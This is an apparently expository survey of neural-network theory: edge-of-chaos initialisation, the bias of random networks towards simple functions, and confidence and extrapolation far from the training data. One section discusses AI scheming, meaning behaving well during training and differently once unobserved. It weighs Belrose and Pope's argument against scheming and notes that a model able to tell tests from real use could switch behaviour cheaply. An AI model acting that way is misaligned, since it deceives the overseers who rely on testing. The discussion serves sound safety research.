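The formula for χ₁ replaces an average over the N units of a layer by its expected value. In a real network this average varies from layer to layer by a relative amount of order 1/√N. Caesar shows why such fluctuations shrink distances in a typical network. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. A typical network then loses 1% of the squared distance every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and about 40% over 100 layers. The mean over many networks stays the same because a few networks get many factors of 1.1 and end up with much larger squared distances.

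A typical network of finite width therefore needs slightly larger weights to be at the edge of chaos. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, the required increase in σ_w² is about 7.9/N at width N, or 0.12 at width 64, where simulations gave 0.14. The correction matters in deep networks. Caesar followed gradients back through 96 layers of width 64 and found that the median squared gradient fell to 0.08 of its value at the output with weights set by the infinite-width formula, but only to 0.83 with the corrected weights.

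More width makes these fluctuations smaller and brings the network closer to its kernel description. Deeper networks need more width, because the corrections to the infinite-width theory are of the order of depth divided by width. A network with 100 units per layer may follow the theory fairly well with three layers but badly with 100 layers.

The initial function keeps its size, however, because the output is a sum of m random contributions, each with a variance proportional to 1/m under the scaling used in kernel theory. Going from 100 units to 10,000 divides the variance of each contribution by a hundred and multiplies the number of contributions by a hundred, so the spread of the sum stays the same.

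### What an infinitely deep network computes

In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) study what kernel-regime training produces when the network is infinitely wide and its depth then goes to infinity. The sign of the output assigns each input to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They leave out f₀, which is equivalent to averaging over infinitely many networks. The networks have no biases, and the activation function φ is rescaled so that E[φ(z)²] = 1.

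A unit's average output, A = E[φ(z)], and its average slope, A′ = E[φ′(z)], largely determine the result. Here z, the unit's total input, is a standard normal variable.

| Condition | What the classifier does | Example of φ |
|---|---|---|
| A ≠ 0 | assigns every new input to the class with more training examples (majority vote) | ReLU |
| A = 0 and A′ = 0 | copies the label of the nearest training example | (x² − 1)/√2 |
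| A = 0 and A′ ≠ 0 | lets all training examples vote, with a weight that rises steeply near each one (singular kernel) | (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 |

If A is not zero, the units' outputs have the same average for every input, so even unrelated inputs become partly similar. With enough depth, every pair of different inputs ends up equally similar. If A is zero, different inputs move towards complete dissimilarity, and the outcome depends on how fast each pair approaches it. For A ≠ 0, Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove majority vote in the ordered and chaotic phases, but at the edge of chaos they prove it only for the activation functions that earlier work had analysed, including ReLU.

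#### ReLU

For a standard normal z, the average of max(0, z)² is ½, so the normalised ReLU is √2·max(0, z). Its average is A = √2/√(2π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56, which puts it in the majority-vote class. Its average squared slope, B′ = E[φ′(z)²], is 2 × ½ = 1. With this normalisation B′ serves as χ₁, so ReLU is exactly at the edge of chaos.

As the depth grows, the kernel between any two different inputs approaches a quarter of the kernel between an input and itself. In this limit, the kernel formula with n training examples gives the same output at every new input, the sum of the labels divided by n + 3. With 60 examples of class +1 and 40 of class −1, that output is 20/103 ≈ 0.19, so the network assigns every new input to class +1.

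Networks of ordinary depth are far from this limit. With five hidden layers, the kernel between two inputs, divided by an input's kernel with itself, is 0.68 for a pair that starts at c = 0.9 and 0.30 for a pair at right angles, so nearby examples still have more than twice the weight of distant ones.

#### The cubic

The cubic in the table equals x/√2 plus (x³ − 3x)/√12. Those two parts are uncorrelated for a standard normal input, and each contributes half of the total variance. In this case each layer turns c into

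c′ = c/2 + c³/2.

The value at c = 0 is A², so A = 0. The slope at c = 0 is A′² = ½, and the slope at c = 1 is B′ = ½ + 3/2 = 2. A pair that starts at c = 0.9 goes to 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.17.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that in this class the kernel, suitably rescaled, approaches a bounded positive function divided by (distance)^α, with

α = −2·log(A′²)/log(B′).

For the cubic, α = −2·log(½)/log(2) = 2. This exponent follows from the two slopes. Each layer doubles the squared distance between two inputs while they are close, and halves their similarity once they are far apart. Halving the initial distance between the inputs divides their squared distance by four, so they take two more layers to move far apart. Their similarity is then halved two fewer times and ends up 4 = 2² times as large. An example at a distance of 0.1 therefore gets about nine times as much weight as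 one at 0.3.

The classifier is optimal if α = d, where d is the dimension of the data. Optimal means that its decisions approach those with the lowest possible error rate as the number of training examples grows. The cubic meets this condition for d = 2, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues give a suitable cubic for every higher dimension. If α is larger than d, the nearest examples dominate the prediction, and if it is smaller, distant examples outweigh them.

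#### How far the theorem reaches

All of these inputs lie on the part of a sphere where no coordinate is negative. The theorem therefore does not cover inputs at a larger scale than the training data, and optimality refers to new inputs from the training distribution. The hidden features are fixed, as always in the kernel regime. Convergence can also be very slow. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a logarithmic rate for singular kernels, so a useful classifier may need an enormous number of examples.

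The restriction to classification also matters, because when A is zero, the outputs at new inputs shrink towards zero as the depth grows, and only their sign carries information. With the cubic, 20 layers and a pair of inputs that starts at c = 0.5, the kernel between the two inputs is less than 10⁻¹¹ of each input's kernel with itself. A network that has to predict a quantity would therefore return practically zero at new inputs.

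This also makes omitting the initial function f₀ a serious problem. This function keeps its usual size at any depth, so in a single randomly initialised network it would be far larger than these tiny outputs and would determine the sign of nearly every prediction. Getting the optimal classifier would require starting from an output of zero or averaging over a vast number of networks.

### Sampling networks at random

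The correlation formulas describe pairs of inputs, but we can also study the effect of architecture by drawing random weights many times and looking at the whole function that each draw produces. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, for a network small enough to count the functions. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output.

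Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions. The network can represent almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in ten billion random draws, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(r·ln 2¹²⁸), which gives about 1.1% for the most common function and one in 89,000 for the thousandth.

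The common functions were all simple as measured by *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which comes from file compression. An algorithm reads the string from left to right and adds each new pattern to a dictionary, and the size of the dictionary is the complexity. An irregular string needs many more entries than a string of 128 zeros or a regular alternation. Lempel-Ziv complexity approximates *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the string. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Other measures gave similar results, including the length of the shortest logical expression for the function and how readily the output flips when one input changes.

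Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of drawing function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a = 1, ten more units of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about a thousand. The bound doesn't prove that there is a bias, because it would also hold if all functions were equally improbable. It predicts the form that a bias takes if there is one. It also leaves room for simple functions that are rare.

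They found a similar correlation for a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs that have a differently classified point nearby. Exact counting is impossible at this size, so the evidence is less direct.

### Which parts of the network produce the bias?

ReLU turns out to be a large part of the answer. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a regular grid with all coordinates between −1 and 1. With two inputs, the outputs form a greyscale picture. They scored these functions in three ways:

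- **Fourier frequency.** Any such picture is a sum of waves. The score is the average frequency of the waves, weighted by their strength. A function with 90% of its strength at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 11 scores 2.
- **Polynomial order.** This works in the same way, but with polynomials of increasing degree instead of waves. A straight line scores low and a curve with many turns scores high.
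- **Lempel-Ziv complexity** of the list of outputs, as above.

The three scores were closely correlated. Nearly all the random ReLU networks had low complexity, regardless of depth or weight size. For tanh, Gaussian and sine activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. GELU and Swish behaved much like ReLU but were slightly sensitive to both.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues worked only with simulations, but the correlation formulas suggest a reason for their results. ReLU layers make the representations of different inputs more similar at any weight scale, which limits how much the network's output can vary. Large weights put a tanh network in the chaotic phase, where each extra layer makes the representations of neighbouring inputs less similar.

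Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth because they let the signal bypass the nonlinear steps. Multiplying hidden values with one another, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Width made no difference. The same components had similar effects in an untrained GPT-2, which already produced fairly repetitive text. Replacing its GELU units with ReLU made the text more repetitive, while using tanh or sine made it less repetitive.

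These results come from untrained networks, and gradient descent adds its own bias. It tends to remove the low-frequency part of the error first, and Yu, Yang and Townsend show that changing the loss function can strengthen or weaken this tendency. To separate this bias from that of the untrained network, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues built a network whose random weights produce all frequencies equally often. Gradient descent could train it, but it did not generalise. They also took an architecture that favours simple functions and initialised it with weights that represented a complex one, and training did not lead to complex solutions. In that experiment, the architecture mattered more than the particular initial function.

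Architecture doesn't fully explain the preference for simple functions. *Deep lifts* (2026) lists two results that suggest the training method also matters. In one, greater width improved networks trained by gradient descent but not networks found by sampling random weights until they fitted the data. In the other, gradient methods beat random sampling at reconstructing a matrix from some of its entries. The biases from architecture and gradient-based training probably reinforce each other in ordinary ReLU networks, but no experiment has yet shown how much each contributes in general.

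### When a preference for simple functions hurts

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple by the same measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues' network generalised worse as the target became more complex, and badly on random functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues tested this with an arithmetic task. The inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct answer depended on the remainder of their sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the answer alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only for divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three if a constant multiplier in front of the activation function had the right value. The best value was larger for the versions in which the answer alternated faster.

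*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) learns the activation function, which consists of straight pieces between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the activation function held fixed, and an outer loop then adjusts the activation function to improve accuracy on held-out data. The paper measures complexity as *total variation*, the total distance the output moves up and down along a straight line between two training inputs. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, and one that goes from 0 to 1 and back five times has a total variation of 10.

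The results depended strongly on the type of task:

- On four standard image-classification datasets, learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended with a curve very similar to GELU.
- When the networks had to predict the number of the image's class as a quantity, learned activation functions were clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
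- On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as credit records, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap.
- On 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks, a single activation function learned for all of them together reached an average score of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU. The score measures accuracy or training speed relative to the best result on each task.

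This comparison somewhat favours the learned functions, because the outer loop tuned them for performance on these same tasks. It still shows that ReLU's simplicity is not an advantage everywhere. Complexity also did not fully explain accuracy, since on one image dataset, networks with ReLU and with learned activation functions differed in accuracy at the same total variation. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise argues that the role of simplicity bias differs between types of image task.

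### Does simple mean good extrapolation?

Most of this evidence concerns inputs from the same region as the training data. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues measured complexity only between −1 and 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues derive an error bound from the simplicity bias, using a theorem from learning theory. If training picks functions in proportion to their probability under random weights, then with confidence 1 − δ the expected error ε satisfies

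−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

where m is the number of training examples and P is the probability that random weights fit them all. For 1,000 examples, P = 10⁻³⁰ and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 7.7%. This is impressive for such a tiny P, but the theorem counts errors only on inputs drawn from the training distribution.

The simplest way to continue a function beyond the training data depends on how simplicity is measured. For example, if the function is x² and the training data lie between −1 and 1, then from x = 1 to x = 5 a constant continuation has a total variation of 0, the tangent has 8, and x² itself has 24. The correct continuation is therefore the least simple of the three by total variation, but the simplest by description length, because "x²" is a shorter rule than "x² up to 1, then 2x − 1". ReLU networks eventually continue in a straight line, so their bias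 far from the data is much closer to low total variation than to short description length.

Simple features can also be the wrong ones. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues trained networks on images of a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the answer. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour and failed on test images where only the digit was informative. A somewhat larger multiplier in front of the activation function made them rely more on the digit. Teney, Jiang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits paired with CIFAR-10 photographs, and the networks made no use of the photographs. With a suitable activation function they used the photographs, but after enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

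*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies the missing step in more general terms. Networks' preference for simple functions explains their good predictions only if the targets people care about are simple in the same sense. This seems to hold for image classification, but with the kind of simplicity that ReLU provides, it fails for a repeating pattern or a parabola beyond the edge of the data.

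### Is a sudden change of behaviour unlikely?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses the simplicity bias to argue that an AI system is unlikely to *scheme*. Scheming means behaving well during training in order to pursue other aims once the system is no longer under control. One of the paper's several arguments against this is that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it had left the test environment. This would be a high-frequency function, so by this argument training is unlikely to produce it.

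Belrose and Pope's essay mainly criticises a *counting argument* for scheming, which holds that training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible aims would lead a system to scheme than to behave well. They reply that the same reasoning predicts that networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The functions that fit those examples but fail on other sums vastly outnumber the ones that succeed, yet the network generalised. The sampling experiments support this reply. The outcome depends on how much of the weight space each function occupies, and simple functions occupy far more of it than their number suggests. This shows that counting is a bad guide, but not that the function with the largest share behaves well in situations unlike the training data.

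The frequency argument also has a problem, because frequency depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Suppose an output has to rise from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0.49 to 0.51. The slope is 50 as a function of x, but only 0.5 as a function of h = 100(x − 0.5). Hidden layers routinely compute new coordinates like h. The sine network of Aguilar and colleagues received sin x and cos x as inputs, so it only had to pass one of them on, whereas the same target oscillates when x is the input.

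Creating the coordinate h takes steep weights, so if the network needs h only for the sudden change, the high frequency has just moved to an earlier layer. But if the network has already learned h for another purpose, the change requires little extra. A language model has to react strongly to small differences in its input anyway, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If it has also learned to distinguish an artificial test from a real request, because this helps it predict text, then behaving differently in the two cases may be a simple function of the features it has learned. Measuring frequency with respect to the raw inputs can't rule this out. That would require measuring it with respect to the model's hidden features, which neither the essay nor the experiments on small networks do.

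The output side has a similar ambiguity. Belrose and Pope's essay criticises Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming. In a reply, Carlsmith asked in what sense a schemer would behave differently after training, since it pursues the same aim throughout. Its actions change abruptly, but the rule that connects its situation to its actions does not. Whether that rule is simple for a neural network is an open question, and the fact that random ReLU functions are low-frequency doesn't settle it.

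The argument is more convincing for inputs close to the training data than for distant ones. The functions x and x + c·max(0, x − 1) agree on any training data with x ≤ 1. For them to differ by 1 at x = 1.01, c must be 100, which gives a sharp bend that a bias towards low frequencies makes unlikely. For them to differ by 1 at x = 10, c only has to be about 0.11, which gives a very slight bend.

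## Do outputs far from the data grow without limit or settle to a constant?

Even a very slight slope matters far from the data when a classifier turns its outputs into probabilities. A classifier computes one score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities by dividing each e^(sₖ) by the sum of these exponentials. With two classes, the leading class gets the probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. People often treat the largest probability as the classifier's confidence and want it to be low for inputs unlike the training data. Some researchers have proved that it approaches 100% far from the data, while others have found that it usually falls.

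### Confidence rises with the scale of the input

Along every ray from the origin, the scores of a ReLU network eventually follow straight lines, and so does the gap between any two scores. If the gap is 0.2t at distance t, the confidence is 55% at t = 1, 88% at t = 10 and more than 99.99% at t = 50, whatever the input at t = 50 looks like.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that in almost every direction, one class's score eventually rises faster than all the others and its probability tends to 1. The result holds for any number of classes, and for MLPs, convolutional networks and residual networks built from linear pieces. The proof requires that no two scores have exactly the same slopes in the outermost linear regions, which is a very weak condition for a trained network.

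Adjusting the scores after training does not help. A common correction divides all the scores by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the gap in the example becomes 0.02t, so the confidence reaches 88% at t = 100 instead of t = 10 and still tends to 100%. A rule that rejects inputs with low confidence also fails, because the confidence is high far from the data.

Hein and colleagues also measured how far away this happens. They generated 10,000 images of random noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor that raised the confidence to 99.9%. The table shows the median factor next to the average confidence on unscaled images. For the "worst nearby noise" column, they searched around each noise image for the most confident prediction.

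| Training images | Own test images | Noise | Worst nearby noise | Factor for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 9.9 |

Most of the scaled images are not valid, because their pixels exceed the maximum brightness. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values have a limited range. But the networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images after the scaled pixels were moved back into the valid range.

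### Unfamiliar images often lead back towards an average answer

The noise column also shows the opposite tendency, since every network was less confident on average on unscaled noise than on its own test images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found more generally that as inputs become less familiar, outputs tend to approach the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input.

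This constant depends on the loss. For cross-entropy it is the share of each class in the training data, and for squared error it is the average of the training targets. For networks that predict a mean and a standard deviation and are trained with Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the optimal constant solution is the mean and standard deviation of the training targets.

The experiments covered eight datasets, these three losses, convolutional networks and a transformer. The changes to the inputs included blurred faces, sketches instead of photographs, and skin images from patients in another country. In most cases, less familiar datasets gave outputs closer to the optimal constant solution. The predicted standard deviations grew, as that solution implies. If unfamiliar inputs simply made all outputs smaller, a classifier's confidence would also fall, but the standard deviations would not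 grow.

#### How they measured distance

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a new dataset was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The score was the average probability that the classifier assigned to the correct choice on the new data, which is 0.5 if it cannot tell the datasets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They measured the distance between an output and the optimal constant solution by the squared difference, or by the Kullback-Leibler divergence when the output described a probability distribution.

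This score does not measure difficulty. If the training set contained cars of every colour and the new dataset contained only the red ones, the score would be high even though the network had seen many red cars. The comparison also requires a similar mix of correct answers in each dataset, because the distances are averages over a dataset.

The evidence for transformers is weaker than would be expected from the number of datasets. It comes from testing DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Amazon reviews. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the reviews the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection by itself moves the outputs towards the optimal constant solution.

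#### Why the outputs move towards this constant

A layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds the biases b. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those of the training inputs' features. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside these directions, so Wφ is smaller. The next layer receives a weaker signal that also aligns less well with that layer's weights, so the signal keeps shrinking from layer to layer. Near the output, little of it is left and the biases determine most of the result.

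As a simplified example, suppose a network estimates a person's age as 35 plus a signal that depends on the photograph. For a familiar photograph of a 65-year-old, the signal is 30. If three layers each pass on only half as much of the signal as usual, the signal falls to 3.75 and the estimate is about 39.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the images further or added more noise, the later layers' signals shrank and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which the weights respond. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, leaving only the biases, the outputs were close to the optimal constant solution. Signals also shrank in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without normalisation layers.

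Kang and colleagues' theory explains part of this for deep, wide ReLU networks trained with very small steps. Each layer of such a network ends up responding to almost only one direction, so the output is small if the input to even one layer has only a small component in that direction. They hypothesise that this happens with unfamiliar inputs, but the theory doesn't show it. If the last layer has a bias, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest to the decision boundary. It matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole dataset.

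#### Where the pattern fails

In two experiments, Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits slightly to cause errors, and the signals grew instead of shrinking while the outputs moved away from the optimal constant solution. Such adversarial changes probably push the features into the directions that the weights respond to.

The other exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its outputs towards the optimal constant solution, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away from it and raised the predicted ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain a strong version of a familiar feature, in which case the signal doesn't fade.

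### One normalisation layer limits the output

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 20, 40 and 60. A later layer therefore receives the same input even if all the values are ten times larger.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analyse what this does to very wide networks in the kernel regime. Without layer normalisation, the similarity k(x, xᵢ) between a new input and a training input can grow without limit as x moves away. If the first layer is linear and layer normalisation follows it, k depends on the two inputs only through

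S = (x·x′/d + β²) / √[(x·x/d + β²)(x′·x′/d + β²)],

where d is the number of inputs and β sets the size of the random biases. S resembles the cosine of the angle between the inputs and never exceeds 1. With one input, β = 1 and a training point at x′ = 1, S is 1 at x = 1, 0.77 at x = 10 and 0.71 at x = 100, and it levels off at 0.707. The output therefore levels off too.

#### The case without normalisation

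Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for wide networks with ReLU or similar activation functions, there is a training set for which the output, averaged over random initialisations, is unbounded. In their construction, every two training inputs form an angle of less than 90 degrees and at least one target value is not zero. The average output then grows without limit at larger and larger multiples of one of the training inputs. Images with raw brightness values easily meet the angle condition because their pixels are never negative. Images often fail it once the average brightness has been subtracted, which is a common preprocessing step, but failing it does not make the output bounded.

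#### Deriving the bound

With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network, Ziomek and colleagues prove that k(x, x) stays below some constant C for every input. A bound on the output follows in a few steps. Let ψ(x) be the list of every weight's influence on the output at x, so that k(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′). Averaged over random starts, the initial function vanishes from the wide-network formula, which leaves

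f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y = ψ(x)·g,

where g is the sum of the lists ψ(xᵢ) for the training inputs, weighted by the entries of K⁻¹y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a product of two lists by the product of their lengths:

|f(x)| ≤ ‖ψ(x)‖ · ‖g‖.

The squared length of ψ(x) is k(x, x), which is at most C. The squared length of g is yᵀK⁻¹y, which is at most ‖y‖²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Together,

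|f(x)| ≤ √(C/λ_min) · ‖y‖.

No quantity on the right depends on x, so the limit holds at every distance.

The bound can still be far above the training answers. For two training inputs with similarity 0.99, correct answers 1 and −1, and C = 1, λ_min is 0.01, ‖y‖ is √2, and the bound is about 14. It is this large because the two inputs are nearly identical under the kernel, although their answers differ.

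Ziomek and colleagues give a slightly different bound, √(C·max|y|/λ_min) times the number of examples, which cannot be right in general. For a single training example with C = λ_min and a correct answer of 4, their formula would limit the output to 2, even at the training example. The derivation above gives a limit of 4, and their conclusion that the output is bounded still holds.

They also address the fact that Lee and colleagues' theorem covers only inputs of length at most 1. For any given input, the kernel formula holds once the network is wide enough, but longer inputs require wider networks. The bound is therefore a result about infinitely wide networks, and a network of ordinary width can deviate from it for longer inputs.

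### Tests on larger proteins and unfamiliar faces

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalisation, the outputs continued the local trend at the edge of the data. With layer normalisation, they soon levelled off, wherever in the network it was placed.

Their protein test used nine measurements per protein to predict a number that describes how its atoms are arranged. The training set contained proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the test set outside that range contained all the larger ones. The table gives R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the test answers.

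| Method | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network without layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The two networks were almost equally accurate on familiar proteins but differed clearly on larger ones, where the network without normalisation made more extreme predictions and its errors grew faster with surface area. Bounded predictions cannot be the whole explanation, since XGBoost, whose predictions are also bounded because it combines decision trees, did worst on the larger proteins.

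The second test estimated ages from photographs of faces, using a pretrained image network followed by two trainable hidden layers. The training data left out people whom the dataset lists under "Others" rather than as White, Black, Asian or Indian. On this excluded group, R² was 0.47 with layer normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalisation before every hidden layer. Normalisation before only the second hidden layer scored lower, but still clearly above the network without normalisation. On the groups included in training, the differences were small. The theorem doesn't predict the improvement on the excluded group, because those faces are not scaled-up versions of the training faces.

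### Why the architecture alone gives no useful limit

A simpler argument covers networks of ordinary size. After layer normalisation, the squares of a layer's m values average 1, so no value can exceed √m in magnitude. If all the information passes through that layer, the remaining layers receive only bounded values, so the output is bounded too. The bound depends on the trained weights and can be very large.

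Ziomek and colleagues show this with a construction that makes layer normalisation almost ineffective. Suppose the network should output z, and a hidden layer holds the four values B, z, −z and −B, with a very large constant B. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is √[(B² + z²)/2]. After normalisation and a suitable rescaling in the next layer, the network outputs

z / √(1 + (z/B)²).

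With B = 1,000, this matches z to within a millionth for z between −1 and 1. At z = 100 the output is 99.5, and as z grows further, the output levels off at 1,000. Increasing B raises this level without limit, so for any fixed limit, some weights with the lowest possible training loss give outputs above it.

The bound √(C/λ_min)·‖y‖ rules out such weights only because it takes training into account. In the kernel regime, gradient descent from ordinary random weights does not produce a huge B unless fitting the data requires one. The theorem does not cover the feature-learning regime.

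### Scale and content have separate effects

The results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues scale an input up along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly change what an image shows while keeping its pixels in the normal range, and their theory limits inputs to length 1. In a ReLU network without biases, f(tx) = t·f(x) for any positive t, so a signal that shrank because the content was unfamiliar grows again when the input is scaled up.

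Suppose such a network with two classes has a score gap of 4 for a familiar image, which means 98% confidence. If two layers each pass on only half of the usual signal for an unfamiliar image of the same length, the gap falls to 1 and the confidence to 73%. Multiplying every pixel of that image by ten raises the gap to 10 and the confidence above 99.99%.

Layer normalisation largely removes the effect of scale but not of content, because it restores the overall size of a layer's values but not their direction. The next layer's weights can therefore still respond weakly to them. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that the signals shrank in much the same way with and without normalisation. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use instead, does not limit the output in this way. After training, it multiplies and shifts each value by fixed numbers, so a ReLU network with batch normalisation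 is still piecewise linear.

According to *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), almost all modern networks use some kind of normalisation, and layer normalisation is especially common in transformers. The paper replaces layer normalisation with a scaled tanh, which also limits the values. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) gradually turns the internal normalisation layers into fixed rescaling, which does not limit the values. By default, though, it keeps the final normalisation layer, which is enough to keep the output bounded for any given set of weights. Inputs to language models can't be scaled up in the same way, because each token has a fixed vector, so they can only be far from the training data by having unfamiliar content or greater length.

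A bounded output is also not necessarily close to the optimal constant solution. A tanh network levels off at a value that depends on its weights, and a network with layer normalisation can level off at different values in different directions. Kang and colleagues show only that outputs tend to move towards the optimal constant solution. The CIFAR-10 network in the first table had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise, while the optimal constant solution gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%.

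### Remedies for overconfidence

A classifier with bounded scores can still be confident far from the data. If the gap between two scores levels off at 4, the confidence stays at 98% however far away the input is. The prediction becomes uncertain only if the scores become equal there, or if the prediction is an average over classifiers that disagree there.

#### Units that respond only near the data

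Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each score is a weighted sum of the terms e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training input xᵢ. Far from all the training inputs every term is nearly zero, so the scores become equal. With K classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

(1/γ) · ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)],

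where A is the largest difference between the weights of any two classes, added up over the training inputs. For ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the distance is about 2.6. Beyond it, every class gets between 9% and 11%.

Some activation functions produce a similar effect. A kernel is *stationary* if it depends only on the difference between two inputs. Activation functions that lead to such kernels are sometimes called stationary activations. One example is a very wide layer of cosine units cos(w·x + b), with normally distributed weights of variance s² and shifts b drawn uniformly from a full period. If only the output weights train, the kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, is proportional to e^(−s²‖x − x′‖²/2), the same bell shape as in an RBF network. With s = 1, the similarity falls to about 1% of its maximum at a distance of 3.

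The trained scores therefore fade to zero far from the data if they started at zero. With m such units, the cosines do not cancel completely, so the similarity keeps fluctuating by about 1/√m of its maximum. This approach also discards any trend in the data, even a correct one.

#### A Bayesian last layer

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) keeps the ReLU features but replaces the last layer's fixed weights with a normal distribution over weights. The classifier then averages its probabilities over this distribution. The paper proves that this is enough to limit confidence far from the data.

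The example with a gap of 0.2t shows why. Suppose the slope now has a mean and standard deviation of 0.2. For large t, each draw of the weights gives a confidence of almost 100% for one class or the other. The slope is positive in 84% of the draws, so the average confidence tends to 84% instead of 100%. The table compares this with the other options for the same classifier. In the layer normalisation row, the gap follows the formula from the previous construction with a ceiling of 4.

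| Classifier | t = 10 | t = 50 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88% | >99.99% | ≈100% |
| Temperature of 10 | 55% | 73% | ≈100% |
| Layer normalisation | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Bayesian last layer | 78% | 84% | 84% |

The limit depends on the chosen standard deviation. At 0.1, the slope is positive in 98% of draws and the classifier remains overconfident. Izmailov and colleagues found that fully Bayesian networks have poor accuracy on corrupted images. One cause is that these networks draw random values for the first-layer weights of pixels that never vary. A Bayesian last layer also avoids this cause, because it does not draw random values for those weights.

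#### Training on noise

Another remedy is to train the network to give low-confidence predictions on inputs clearly outside the training distribution. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident predictions on them. Their method also searches near each noise image for the image with the most confident prediction and penalises that one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence from 100% to 11% on noise images found by such a search, and from 80% to 26% on images of house numbers. The error on ordinary test images barely changed.

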